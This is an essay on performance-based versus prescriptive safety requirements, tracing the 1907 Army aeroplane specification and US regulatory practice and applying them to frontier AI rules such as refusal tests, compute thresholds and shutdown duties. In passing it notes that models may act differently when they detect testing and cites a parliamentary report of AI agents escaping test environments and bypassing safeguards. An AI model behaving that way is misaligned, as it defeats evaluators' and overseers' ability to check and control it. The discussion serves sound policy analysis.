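# Performance-based and prescriptive requirements for AI safety: when to specify outcomes and when to specify methods

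## Two ways to write a requirement

A requirement states what a product must achieve, or what its maker must do, before a buyer will pay for the product or a regulator will allow it. A specification gathers the requirements for one product. Whether people are buying aircraft or drafting building codes, they can write requirements in two basic forms. A performance specification states the result and how someone will check it, and leaves the method open. A prescriptive specification fixes the design, material, technique or action. Engineers also call a prescriptive specification a design or detail specification, and writers on regulation mostly call the pair "performance standards" and "design standards". *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with car exhausts. A regulator can limit emissions, or it can require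 every car to carry a particular type of catalytic converter, the device that makes exhaust less toxic.

Anyone who writes safety requirements for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time) now faces the same choice. A rule can state what a model must not do or how a developer must build it. Procurement officers and safety regulators have more than a century of experience with both forms, much of it with how each one goes wrong.

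### A flying machine, bought by result

In December 1907 the US Army's Signal Corps advertised for a heavier-than-air flying machine in Specification No. 486. The Corps wanted a machine that could carry two people with a combined weight of about 350 pounds, plus fuel for 125 miles, and reach at least 40 miles per hour in still air. It left the general dimensions to the manufacturer. Bidders had to send scale drawings, describe their engine and name the materials of the frame, planes and propellers, but the Corps let them make those choices.

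Much of the rest concerns verification, which means checking by test, inspection, analysis or demonstration that a product meets a requirement. Officers would time the machine from a flying start over a measured course of more than five miles, once against the wind and once with it. In the endurance trial, the machine had to stay in the air for at least an hour, steer in all directions without difficulty, and land where it began, fit to take off again. The maker got three attempts at each trial, had to finish within thirty days of delivery, and paid for everything. The Corps would not pay for the machine until it had passed. Nobody was going to fly the full 125 miles in the fuel requirement, since an hour at 40 miles per hour covers only about a third of that distance. The Corps presumably checked that requirement by calculating from fuel consumption.

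The Corps also tied the price to the machine's speed. It would pay the full contract price for a machine that flew at 40 miles per hour. The price rose or fell by ten percentage points for each mile per hour above or below that, up to 140 percent at 44 and down to 60 percent at 36. The Corps would reject any machine slower than 36.

Montgomery and colleagues, drawing on David Hemenway's 1980 work, say that such a requirement needs a statement of the quality wanted, a number, and a test. The speed paragraphs of No. 486 have all three, but other paragraphs do not. The Corps wanted a machine simple enough for "an intelligent man" to master "within a reasonable length of time", but gave no number of days. It also wanted "some device to permit of a safe descent" if the propelling machinery failed, but described no trial for it.

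Wilbur and Orville Wright won the contract. The common belief that the Corps had written the specification around their aeroplane was only partly true. According to the note introducing one online transcription, *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*, the brothers had at that point never carried a passenger, flown faster than 35 miles per hour or covered more than 24 miles in a flight. They had told an Army officer what they could deliver, and the Corps required them to deliver it.

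*The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (Bradsher, 2019) describes a crash during the preliminary flights at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 17 September 1908. A crack in the right propeller loosened it, the propeller fouled a rudder wire, and the machine fell from about 125 feet, killing the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, and seriously injuring Orville Wright. The failure began in the propelling machinery, where the Corps had asked for protection but had set no trial to test it, though it would be a stretch to blame the crash on the wording of the specification.

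The brothers came back in 1909 with a rebuilt machine. On 27 July Orville flew for 1 hour, 12 minutes and 40 seconds with a passenger. Three days later he flew the speed course, at 37.735 miles per hour out and 47.431 back. The Army's board averaged the two speeds to get 42.583, and the Wrights received $25,000 plus a $5,000 bonus. Averaging the speeds cancels out a steady wind along the course, so it suits a requirement about speed in still air. Dividing the whole distance by the whole flying time would have given about 42.03, just enough for the same bonus. Two parties who specify a result also have to agree how to measure it before they can settle payment.

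The Army wanted a useful military aircraft, but nobody could measure usefulness at Fort Myer. The timed course was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that nobody can measure directly. When a proxy doesn't fully match its purpose, it leaves room for gaming, which means satisfying the wording or the test of a requirement without serving its purpose, whether or not anyone breaks a law. The Wrights came nowhere near cheating, and their machine was good, but they read the test closely. The Army let them pick the passenger for the speed run, and they picked Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois, who had never been up in an aeroplane. He later wrote that they chose him for his small size, light weight and skill with maps, since a heavier man would have slowed the machine and cost the brothers money. The specification's 350-pound figure appears in the paragraph on carrying capacity, and the paragraphs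 on speed name no load. After the flight, Orville said that the machine could have made 45 miles per hour in better conditions. When someone asked whether he would go up again to prove it, he replied, "We have met the government requirements, and I think we shall stop there."

### The same machine as a drawing

An army that already had a proven design could instead have specified how to build the aeroplane. The machine the Wrights brought in 1909 had a span of 30 feet 6 inches, a length of 28 feet 11 inches and a wing area of 415 square feet. It weighed 740 pounds empty and had a frame of spruce and ash, a covering of unbleached cotton, and a water-cooled, four-cylinder engine of 30 horsepower. A drawing with those figures and the permitted tolerances would be a prescriptive specification.

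A prescriptive specification would have been much easier to check. An inspector could have done most of the work on the ground with a tape measure and a set of scales, without risking anyone's life or arguing about how the wind affected a test flight. But the buyer would have taken on the risk that the design was wrong. A maker whose parts matched the drawing would have met every requirement even if the aircraft couldn't stay up for an hour, and the Army would have had to reject a rival whose wing was better but didn't match the drawing.

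The Army could not have made that drawing in December 1907 because it did not know how to build an aeroplane, but it did know how to time one. The writer of a prescriptive specification must already know a method that works, while the writer of a performance specification must be able to recognise and measure the result.

### Ends of a scale

Few real requirements are purely performance-based or purely prescriptive. Even No. 486 is partly prescriptive, since the Corps ruled out any machine with a gasbag. Montgomery and colleagues put "Be safe" at the performance extreme, repeating a joke that one of them often heard at the US aviation regulator.

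The best-known remark on the unclear line between the two forms comes from a First Circuit case, *Wood v. General Motors Corp* (1988). Patricia Wood was riding without a seat belt in a 1976 Chevrolet Blazer when it left the road and hit a tree. The crash left her quadriplegic. She sued under state law, arguing that the car was defective because it had no air bags or similar protection. General Motors replied that the Blazer met the federal safety standard and that federal law did not let states set a different one.

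One of Wood's answers relied on the difference between performance standards and design standards. Congress had authorised the federal regulator to issue only performance standards. A Senate committee had compared these to a building code that sets the load a wall must carry and leaves the builder "free to choose his own materials and designs". Wood argued that a verdict that cars need air bags would amount to a design standard, which could never conflict with a performance standard because the two are different sorts of thing.

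The majority did not accept this. The judges wrote that the two forms are distinct in analysis, but "in practice the line is not so clear". They gave the example of night driving. A rule that drivers must have some way of seeing after dark states a result, and a rule that cars must have lights states a design, yet the two require almost the same thing. The federal standard in the case mixed the two forms. It dealt with protecting people in a crash, which is a result, but it gave the makers of vehicles like the Blazer three options, one of which was lap and shoulder belts with a warning system. The court held that federal law barred the air-bag claim, with one judge dissenting.

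Montgomery and colleagues accept the court's point about lights but find it a little unimaginative, since infrared equipment might one day let a driver see in the dark more cheaply. This seems right, and it also explains why the court's example works so well. When only one method is known, requiring the result has nearly the same effect as requiring the method, but the two requirements differ once somebody finds another method.

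Rules that specify outcomes also vary in how tightly they are worded. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of regulators and researchers, give the example of vegetation beside railway track. A loose rule could tell the railway to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight rule could tell it to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. Both leave the railway free to mow, spray or dig. An inspector has to judge what counts as a hazard under the loose rule, but only has to measure a distance under the tight one. However, three feet is a proxy for fire risk and clear sightlines, so dry brush four feet away complies even if it is a fire hazard. A regulator can also reintroduce prescription through the test for compliance. Coglianese and Nash describe a regulator that sets an overall level of safety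 for a nuclear plant and then dictates the modelling methods the operator must use to show that the plant meets it. This can leave the operator with little freedom in practice, even though the rule formally lets it choose how to reach that level.

### How outcomes became the official preference

Coglianese and Nash trace the idea of requiring results to the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder had to make the walls of a house solid. It became a stated policy of modern governments mostly in the last half-century. Montgomery and colleagues, following Hemenway, find that US federal agencies had come to agree by 1980 that performance standards were preferable.

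President Clinton made that view a standing instruction in 1993. Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review*, required agencies, where feasible, to specify performance objectives "rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". The White House budget office went further in its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, which called performance standards "generally superior". President Obama repeated Clinton's instruction in nearly the same words in Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011). The 1993 order is still in force. President Trump's February 2025 amendment (Federal Register, 2025) changed which agencies the order covers but kept the preference for performance objectives. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that the current administration has formally endorsed it.

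Over the decades, the US armed forces had built up a large body of military specifications. Defense Secretary William Perry tried to reduce their use in a memorandum of 29 June 1994, *Specifications & Standards* (1994). Programmes buying new systems had to use performance specifications. If that was impracticable, they had to use a non-government standard, and they could use a military specification only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". Perry wanted to gain access to commercial technology, lower costs and put contractors in charge of detailed design. He exempted naval nuclear propulsion, whose director would determine the specifications for ships' reactors. Congress's auditors were cautious about the programme's chances, and pointed out in GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) that the department had been trying to do this for more than 20 years "with only modest success". The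 department dropped the waiver requirement in 2005 and has brought back some of the standards it had cancelled.

Civilian purchasing follows the same order of preference, under the name of performance-based acquisition. *Part 11* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government buying, requires agencies, as far as practicable, to describe what they need as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics. *Subpart 11.1* ranks performance-oriented documents above detailed design-oriented ones, and puts only documents that a law makes mandatory above both. The council that maintains the rulebook proposed revisions to 20 parts on 23 June 2026, but the proposals give no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). A separate presidential order of April 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting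 Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), makes fixed-price contracts "with performance-based considerations" the default, but it concerns how the government pays contractors, not how it describes what it wants.

The preference also appears in international trade law. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires member states to base their technical regulations on performance rather than on design or descriptive characteristics "wherever appropriate." The concern is protectionism, because a country that writes its own manufacturers' usual designs into law can shut out a foreign product that works just as well.

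Each of these texts allows exceptions, either through a phrase such as "where feasible", "as far as practicable" or "wherever appropriate" or through a waiver, and officials use these exceptions often. Coglianese and Nash found that ten years after Clinton's order, many regulations still required particular technologies, procedures or behaviour. They thought there might be good reasons for this. A regulator can only enforce a result that it can specify, measure and monitor, and reliable information about performance is sometimes impossible to get.

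### One AI requirement, written twice

Suppose a government worries that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could specify a result by requiring that the model give no meaningful help with such a weapon. It could instead specify a method by requiring the developer to filter listed topics out of the training data, which is the text and other material the model learns from.

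The outcome version addresses the harm directly. It leaves the developer free to filter the data, train the model to refuse, screen its answers, or use a method nobody has thought of yet. By Hemenway's count, though, it lacks two of its three parts, because it puts no number on "meaningful" and includes no test. The closest equivalent to the speed trial would be an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used as evidence about its risks. Evaluators might ask the model hard questions about dangerous biology, or compare how well novices do on a harmless laboratory task with and without its help. They cannot let anyone build the weapon, so whatever they measure will be a proxy. An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem the Signal Corps did not have when it timed the Wrights' machine.

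The method version is closer to the drawing. An auditor with the list of topics, the filtering software and a sample of the data could check compliance fairly well. But the developer has complied once the filter has run, even if the model pieces together the dangerous knowledge from permitted material or a user later supplies the missing documents. The rule works only to the extent that removing those topics removes the ability.

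In 1907 the Army could not have specified how to build a flying machine, but it could reliably time one in flight. A buyer who orders more copies of a proven machine can specify the design and skip the performance test. For the worst things a frontier model might do, a regulator may have neither a reliable measure of the outcome nor a method it knows will secure that outcome. The question is which form of requirement improves safety more in that position, and whether using both would cover the gaps in each.

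## Four kinds of safety requirement, and cases that are hard to sort

Regulators often disagree about whether a given rule demands an outcome or a method. In 2000 the US pipeline safety agency began requiring operators of large pipelines to run programmes for finding, ranking and repairing defects, and it called these rules performance-based. It later asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, whether regulators of dangerous industries should use more performance-based rules. Their report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), dropped the term and instead sorted requirements into four kinds.

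### Means or ends, part or whole

The scheme combines two distinctions. A rule about means requires a firm to take or avoid an action, while a rule about ends requires it to achieve or avoid a result. A micro rule addresses one contributor to a harm, while a macro rule requires the firm to address the harm as a whole. The committee illustrated micro and macro rules with the US agency for road vehicles. To reduce deaths and injuries in crashes, the agency issues hundreds of standards for contributors such as lighting, braking and stability. To save fuel, it sets an average fuel economy that each manufacturer's fleet must reach, without regulating weight, engine size or aerodynamics.

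*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter by a National Academies committee, gives examples of all four combinations. Micro-means rules are prescriptive specifications, such as requirements to install a particular type of valve, inspect equipment at set intervals, or build a pipeline from a stated grade of steel. Micro-ends rules are performance specifications, such as requirements that an electrical component pass a test for shock resistance, that a plant keep its sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit, or that a building's owner show that everyone can get out within a set time. The committee also put pollution taxes and tradable permits in this group, because they apply to the quantity a firm emits and the firm decides how to emit less.

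Under a macro-means rule, usually called a management-based requirement, a firm must manage its risks. It must analyse the threats it faces, run a safety programme and revise it at regular intervals, but it chooses its own valves and procedures.

A macro-ends rule, or general duty, requires a firm to avoid the harm the rule is ultimately meant to prevent, and governments enforce it mainly through penalties or liability. US employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and offshore operators are liable for oil spills. Such a rule doesn't list precautions, but the prospect of paying can still lead people to take them. The committee gives the example of the small sign that cleaners put out on a wet floor.

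The fuel-economy average also concerns the whole problem, and the regulator can check it routinely because cars burn fuel all the time. A regulator who set a yearly limit on well blowouts would learn almost nothing about most operators, which go many years without one.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Prescriptive specification: install a particular type of valve | Performance specification: keep sulphur dioxide below a limit |
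| **Macro** | Management-based requirement: run a safety programme and revise it | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

### Why the usual labels mislead

The committee heard people describe the same regulations as risk-based, goal-based, principle-based, management-based and performance-based. Many of its members began the study mistakenly believing that management rules were called "performance-based" because they required some safety result. When the committee matched common labels to its four cells, it listed "performance-based regulation" under both micro-ends and macro-means. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, mention other names for management rules, including "enforced self-regulation", "reflexive" regulation and "systems-based" standards.

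According to the committee, people gave performance specifications and management rules the same name because both leave a firm some freedom. They differ in what would prove a breach. A pipeline operator obeys a management rule if it has a complete, well-run programme, even if its pipe bursts, and breaks the rule if it has no programme, even if it has never had a spill. The rule requires a particular kind of activity, and the firm can't substitute another kind that works as well. A committee member and the study's director therefore describe management rules as "mislabeled" when people call them performance-based, in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*.

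The mistake can also mislead people outside the profession, who may suppose that a rule called performance-based holds firms to a lower accident rate. The National Academies committee found that management rules seldom set such a target, and that a firm could hardly demonstrate a fall in catastrophes that were already rare. The committee also suspected that "performance" is simply a popular word in government, and that attaching it to a proposal improves the proposal's chances.

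Some people also stretch "prescriptive" to cover any rule that leaves firms little choice, including outcome limits that only one technology can meet. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its exhaust limits by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because no other available technology could meet the new limit. In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, the White House budget office similarly calls it "misleading and inappropriate" to describe a standard as performance-based when there is only one feasible way to meet it.

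The committee still counted such a limit as a rule about ends, which seems the better choice. Under the budget office's usage, a rule would change category whenever an engineer found a second method, even though its wording and the evidence of a breach would stay the same. An engine maker with a second method could use it at once to meet an exhaust limit, but would need a waiver or an amendment if the rule required converters.

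### Principles and rules

The loose and tight rules about trackside vegetation both stated outcomes. They differed in how specific they were, which is a separate scale that runs from broad principles an inspector must interpret to specific rules an inspector can simply check.

This scale is separate from the others, though they are easy to confuse. "Be safe", which Montgomery and colleagues put at the performance extreme, specifies an outcome, covers the whole problem and is vague, but those properties don't have to go together. "No passenger may die" also specifies an outcome for the whole problem, yet it is quite precise. "Use monitoring technology" specifies a method but is vague, since it leaves the choice of sensor open.

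All four kinds of requirement can be loosely or tightly specified. A regulator can ask for a comprehensive risk plan, or can list the start-up procedures, emergency operations and inspections that the plan must contain. A law can impose liability for failing to operate safely, which a court would have to interpret, or for an explosion, which would need no interpretation. The table below gives loose and tight examples for an AI developer, with illustrative numbers.

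| Kind | Loose wording | Tight wording |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Remove dangerous biology from the training data | Remove every document that a named filter flags under 40 listed topics |
| Micro-ends | The model must reliably refuse to help with biological weapons | The model must refuse at least 98 percent of 2,000 test questions chosen by the regulator |
| Macro-means | Manage catastrophic risks responsibly | Write a plan covering listed threats, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to review it every year |
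| Macro-ends | Do not cause a catastrophe | Pay damages if the model contributes to an event that kills 100 people or more |

China's standard for generative AI sets required refusal rates, which are tight micro-ends rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, is mainly a management rule. Jonas Schuett and colleagues have proposed that governments start with principles for frontier AI and add rules later, which would be a move from left to right in the table. A regulator could make that move in any row.

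The National Academies cite New Zealand, where the government wrote performance standards for buildings so vaguely that officials struggled to enforce them. More precise wording might have avoided this problem, whether the rules were prescriptive or performance-based.

### Six ways for outcome requirements to differ

Two performance specifications for the same hazard can have very different effects. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, identifies six ways they vary. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a talk to the pipeline agency's advisers, names the two ends of each. One is specificity, which ranges from loose to tight. The refusal test in the table can illustrate the other five.

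A required outcome can be close to the regulator's goal or far from it. Britain's offshore regulator requires lifeboat places for 150 percent of the workers on a platform, which does not prevent an explosion. The US limit on mercury from power plants is much closer to its goal, because mercury causes the illnesses the limit is meant to prevent. A requirement that AI models refuse to help with attacks is some distance from the goal of preventing them, since someone planning an attack could ask innocent-looking questions or use a different model.

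A requirement can even work against its goal if the outcome it specifies is far from that goal. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) reports that the US first required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them either, and some who got them open left them that way, which increased the risk of poisoning.

Regulators can measure performance directly, for example by monitoring what comes out of a chimney, or predict it by testing a product under conditions like those of real use or accepting a computer simulation. A model's refusal rate on 2,000 test questions is a prediction of how it will respond to real users. To measure that, a regulator would have to sample their conversations. The accuracy of a prediction depends on how closely the test conditions match real use. The first US air-bag standard used crash dummies the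 size of an average man, and air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

A regulator can base the required level on an ideal, such as a risk too small to worry about, or on what firms can achieve with current technology. If the best refusal rate any developer has reached is 98 percent, then 98 percent is a feasible standard, but that doesn't show the remaining 2 percent is harmless.

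Requirements also differ in whom or what they regulate. A limit can apply to each smokestack or to a whole factory, and under a factory limit a clean stack can make up for a dirty one. This kind of averaging suits pollutants whose harm depends on the total, but it works poorly for weapons advice because an attacker would use the model that refuses least. A developer with ten models could meet a 98 percent average refusal rate if nine of them refused every question about weapons and the tenth refused only 80 percent.

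Finally, either the regulator must prove that a firm missed the required level, or the firm must prove that it met it. Who bears this burden of proof matters little when a test is cheap and decisive, but when the evidence is ambiguous, the party that bears it loses.

### A training-compute threshold

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetical steps of training, and the threshold in SB 53 is 10^26 FLOP. Developers are allowed to exceed the threshold, so it isn't a performance limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats such thresholds as a way to decide which companies a policy covers, and calls them "often imperfect but necessary". A threshold doesn't fit any cell of the four-way scheme, because it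 doesn't require any action or level of safety. It only determines which developers must meet the law's other requirements.

A developer can therefore breach the duties that a threshold triggers, such as notifying the regulator or writing a risk plan, but not the threshold itself. The developer knows how much computation it used, or can work it out. An outsider can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity that did useful work. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and spends 40 percent of that capacity on training, about 29,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days. A regulator with the data centre's records could check the estimate fairly well, but a rival or a journalist would have to guess most of the inputs.

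A law that forbade anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would use the same number differently. It would be a micro-means rule because it would require developers to avoid an action, and the training run itself would break the law.

Firms can also escape coverage without becoming safer. The National Academies describe a study of US rules that required risk plans from companies holding hazardous chemicals. Some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to get below the threshold, and the danger grew because some of the new storage was unsafe. An AI developer could likewise stop just below a threshold and improve its model in ways the metric doesn't measure. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the threshold, partly because the technology changes so fast.

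### Test results without a pass mark

Suppose the law requires a developer to run a set of evaluations on each new model and publish the scores, but sets no pass mark. This is a rule about means, though it too can look like a performance specification because the scores describe outcomes. A developer whose model does terribly still complies by running the tests and publishing the scores. It would breach the rule by failing to run the tests, failing to publish, or publishing something false, and none of these depends on how well the model does.

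The National Academies put disclosure duties in two categories, depending on their purpose. A duty is micro-means if it is meant to inform consumers, and macro-means if it is meant to make the firm face its own contribution to the problem. This is awkward because legislators often have both purposes, and an inspector would check the same things either way.

Taking a measurement is something a firm does, whatever the reading, so a requirement to measure specifies an action. Even specialists sometimes classify it as an outcome. Coglianese lists "conduct certain observations or measurements" among examples of required outcomes, although the committee he served on had used the same phrase as an example of a required action.

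Anyone can check whether a developer has published its results. Checking whether they are true, or whether the developer ran the tests a dozen times and published the best run, requires access to the model and the test records. If the law added a minimum score, it would also contain a micro-ends rule, and a truthful report of a low score would become evidence of a breach.

### A shutdown against the clock

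A law might require a developer to be able, within sixty seconds of an order, to stop every copy of a model it operates. This is a micro-ends rule because it concerns one contributor to the danger and specifies a result and a time limit but not the mechanism. It resembles the committee's example of evacuating a building within a set time. "Install an emergency stop" would be a micro-means rule. "Install an emergency stop that works within sixty seconds" would mix the two, like the committee's example of a pressure-relief valve that must open at a stated pressure.

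A copy of the model still running after sixty seconds would be a breach, but the drafters would first have to decide whether the clock starts when the regulator sends the order or when the developer receives it. They would also have to decide whether "stopped" means that the model produces no more output or that the computers have ceased all work on it, and whether failing a drill is a breach or only failing to obey a real order. Without drills, the regulator might not learn that the shutdown was too slow until an emergency.

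An inspector with a stopwatch and access to the developer's control systems could observe a drill, but would see only the copies the developer knows about, not a stolen copy on someone else's computers. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't stop the copies that other people have downloaded. A rule limited to copies the developer operates would leave out those downloaded copies, while such a developer could never meet a rule covering every copy in the world.

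### A ban on a capability

Suppose a law forbids anyone to release a model that can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. The ban is better understood as a micro-ends rule, though it may seem to be a rule about means because it tells the developer not to do something. Whether a release is lawful depends on what the model can do, so an inspector could not judge compliance by watching only the developer's actions. The rule is micro because the instructions are only one contributor to an attack, which also takes materials and a person willing to carry it out.

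The developer is in breach even if nobody asks for the instructions, whereas penalties under a general duty usually follow some harm. The developer may also break the law unknowingly, because developers don't choose each of a model's abilities and can overlook some.

Evaluators can prove that a model has the ability by getting it to produce the instructions once, but failing to get them doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because someone with a better-phrased request or extra software might succeed. If the regulator must prove that the ability exists, a developer can release any model whose dangerous abilities nobody has found yet. Requiring the developer to prove absence instead could, on a strict reading, block almost every capable model, including many harmless ones. A regulator could avoid this problem by naming the tests that count as proof. The developer would then only have to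 pass those tests, and the public would be protected only as far as the tests could reveal the ability.

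## The argument for stating outcomes

Supporters of outcome requirements usually give several reasons at once, and those reasons depend on one another. As a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The authority can say what outcome it wants.
2. The firm knows better than the authority how to achieve it.
3. Methods change faster than rules.
4. Freedom to choose the method lowers costs and encourages better methods.
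5. Someone can check whether the firm has achieved the outcome.

If all five premises are true, the authority should state the outcome and leave the method to the firm. The middle three explain what society gains from leaving the method open, and the first and last are conditions for getting those gains safely. A firm can't aim at an outcome nobody has stated, and if nobody can check the result, the firm is free to choose a method that doesn't work. All five premises largely held for the Signal Corps in 1907, at least for speed. Assume for now that a reliable check exists for AI systems too. The other premises still face problems.

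### Naming the outcome

A regulator may not be able to list the outcomes it cares about for a general-purpose AI model. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare such a model to a Swiss army knife. Many of its harms come from how and where people use it, so a regulator can't find them by examining the technology alone. They give the example of a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and a standard for the accuracy of orders would not cover that danger. They conclude that performance standards will be incomplete unless a regulator can specify every problem in advance, and that in many or most cases these standards may be as unworkable as prescriptive rules. They would rather require firms to manage their own risks.

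They make an exception for narrow, well-defined uses, even those built on a general-purpose model. One of their examples is a legal research tool that checks citations. A regulator can list most of what could go wrong with such a tool, and could require, say, that it catch 99 percent of citations to cases that don't exist.

Their argument shows that a list of outcomes can't be complete, but an incomplete list can still be useful. People use models in countless ways, but many different uses can lead to the same harm. A biological attack is the same outcome whether the attacker got the model's help by posing as a student or by pretending to write a novel. A regulator who mainly wants to prevent a few extreme harms only has to name those. The list would still miss harms nobody foresaw, and frontier models seem more likely than most products to cause some. A duty to "be safe" would formally cover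 them, but Coglianese and Crum point out that a binding principle too vague to measure works much like liability, because courts work out what it requires after something has gone wrong.

To state an outcome, an authority has to name a harm and also say how much risk of it is acceptable. The UK has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. This is the first of ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework that the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

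A minister could write such a definition in a sentence: the chance that a model contributes to 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in 100,000 per year. This is politically difficult because the minister would be announcing a tolerable chance of mass death. It is also difficult because, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, there is continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A government can set a threshold while experts disagree about the odds, but the experts will then disagree about which models meet it. The UK's gap doesn't prove that an authority can't state the outcome, but anyone who relies on the premise that it can do so for frontier AI is relying on work that at least one leading government has yet to do.

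Andrea Dean of Georgetown University Law Center objects to the approach itself in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dean on Performance-Based AI Governance* (2026). Dean criticizes regulation that permits AI systems according to technical measures such as accuracy, fairness or robustness. Dean argues that such regulation relies on metrics that soon lose relevance, turns questions of value into technical ones, and shifts power from democratic bodies to industry. One of Dean's case studies is police use of facial recognition. Suppose a law allowed any system that misidentifies fewer than one face in 10,000. Engineers would eventually meet that standard, but many people who oppose the technology don't want the police to scan crowds at all, and a more accurate scanner would give them more reason to object.

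Other recent work supports the point about power. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that build and sell AI also play a key role in designing the evaluations that governments use to oversee it. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly, but that leaving the job to industry lets private companies make choices that belong to the public.

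The best reply to Dean's critique is that a threshold is itself a value judgement, and a legislature can make it openly, which is roughly what the MPs want. The critique seems strongest where people object to a use however well the system performs, as with facial recognition. It is weaker for biological weapons, where almost everyone agrees about the harm and the disagreement is over how much risk to accept. One of Dean's own alternatives, "AI Independence", is close to a prescriptive specification. It is a design constraint under which important systems must not rely on AI. It adapts an idea from election security, where a voting system is software-independent if an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the result.

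### Who knows how to do it

Few people dispute that AI developers know more than regulators about making models safe. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them far more than other institutions can, and give them unrestricted access to the models. Coglianese and Crum agree that firms are usually better placed to understand the problems with their tools, but they add that the firms must have the right incentives. Without those incentives, a firm that knows the best method may still choose a cheaper one.

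Schuett and colleagues therefore propose giving developers freedom under close supervision. Governments would begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier AI "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent third parties would monitor how developers comply, perhaps with some regulators permanently based in the developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile build expertise and write more specific rules as good practice emerges. Most of the early principles state outcomes. On misuse, for example, standards bodies would set a required level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and leave the techniques to developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes something similar for the UK, including a duty not to impose "intolerable risks" on society, though this wording again leaves open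 which risks are tolerable.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their proposal, and say that a heavier reliance on rules might be better if any of them fails. They wrote in 2024, and by late 2026 the assumptions have held up unevenly:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly. This still holds, as the disagreements that Rough describes suggest.
- Many safety practices are new and unsettled. This mostly holds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards, which would be surprising in a field with mature practices.
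- Developers are best placed to invent safety practices. This probably holds, mainly because they control access to the models.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. This holds, but Schuett and colleagues admit that it cuts both ways. Companies may abuse the freedom that principles give them, or they may treat rules as boxes to tick.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information. In the UK this is now only half true. The government's AI Security Institute is an internationally recognised centre for testing models, but it isn't a regulator, and it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.
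- Regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is the most doubtful of the seven.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. This still seems true of the large companies the proposal has in mind, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Judging a piece of work is often easier than writing instructions for it, so the sixth assumption is plausible in general. But a judge needs some idea of what counts as success. The MPs' list of gaps includes independent verification of safety claims and evidence of safety before release, so this kind of judging has barely begun in the UK. If regulators turn out to be poor judges, that wouldn't justify detailed rules, because a regulator who can't tell whether a method works shouldn't require everyone to use it.

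The premise that firms know more than the regulator is also only comparative. A developer can know far more than the regulator and still not know enough to make its model safe. Coglianese and Crum note that developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. The Army could reasonably order a flying machine that nobody had yet built, because failure would be obvious and would cost it almost nothing. If nobody knows how to make a frontier model safe enough, a strictly enforced outcome requirement works as a ban on releasing such models until somebody learns how. That may be the right policy, and it gives developers a strong reason to work on the problem. If the regulator enforces the requirement loosely, each developer releases a model based on its best guess about safety, and the public is exposed to the models whose developers guessed wrong.

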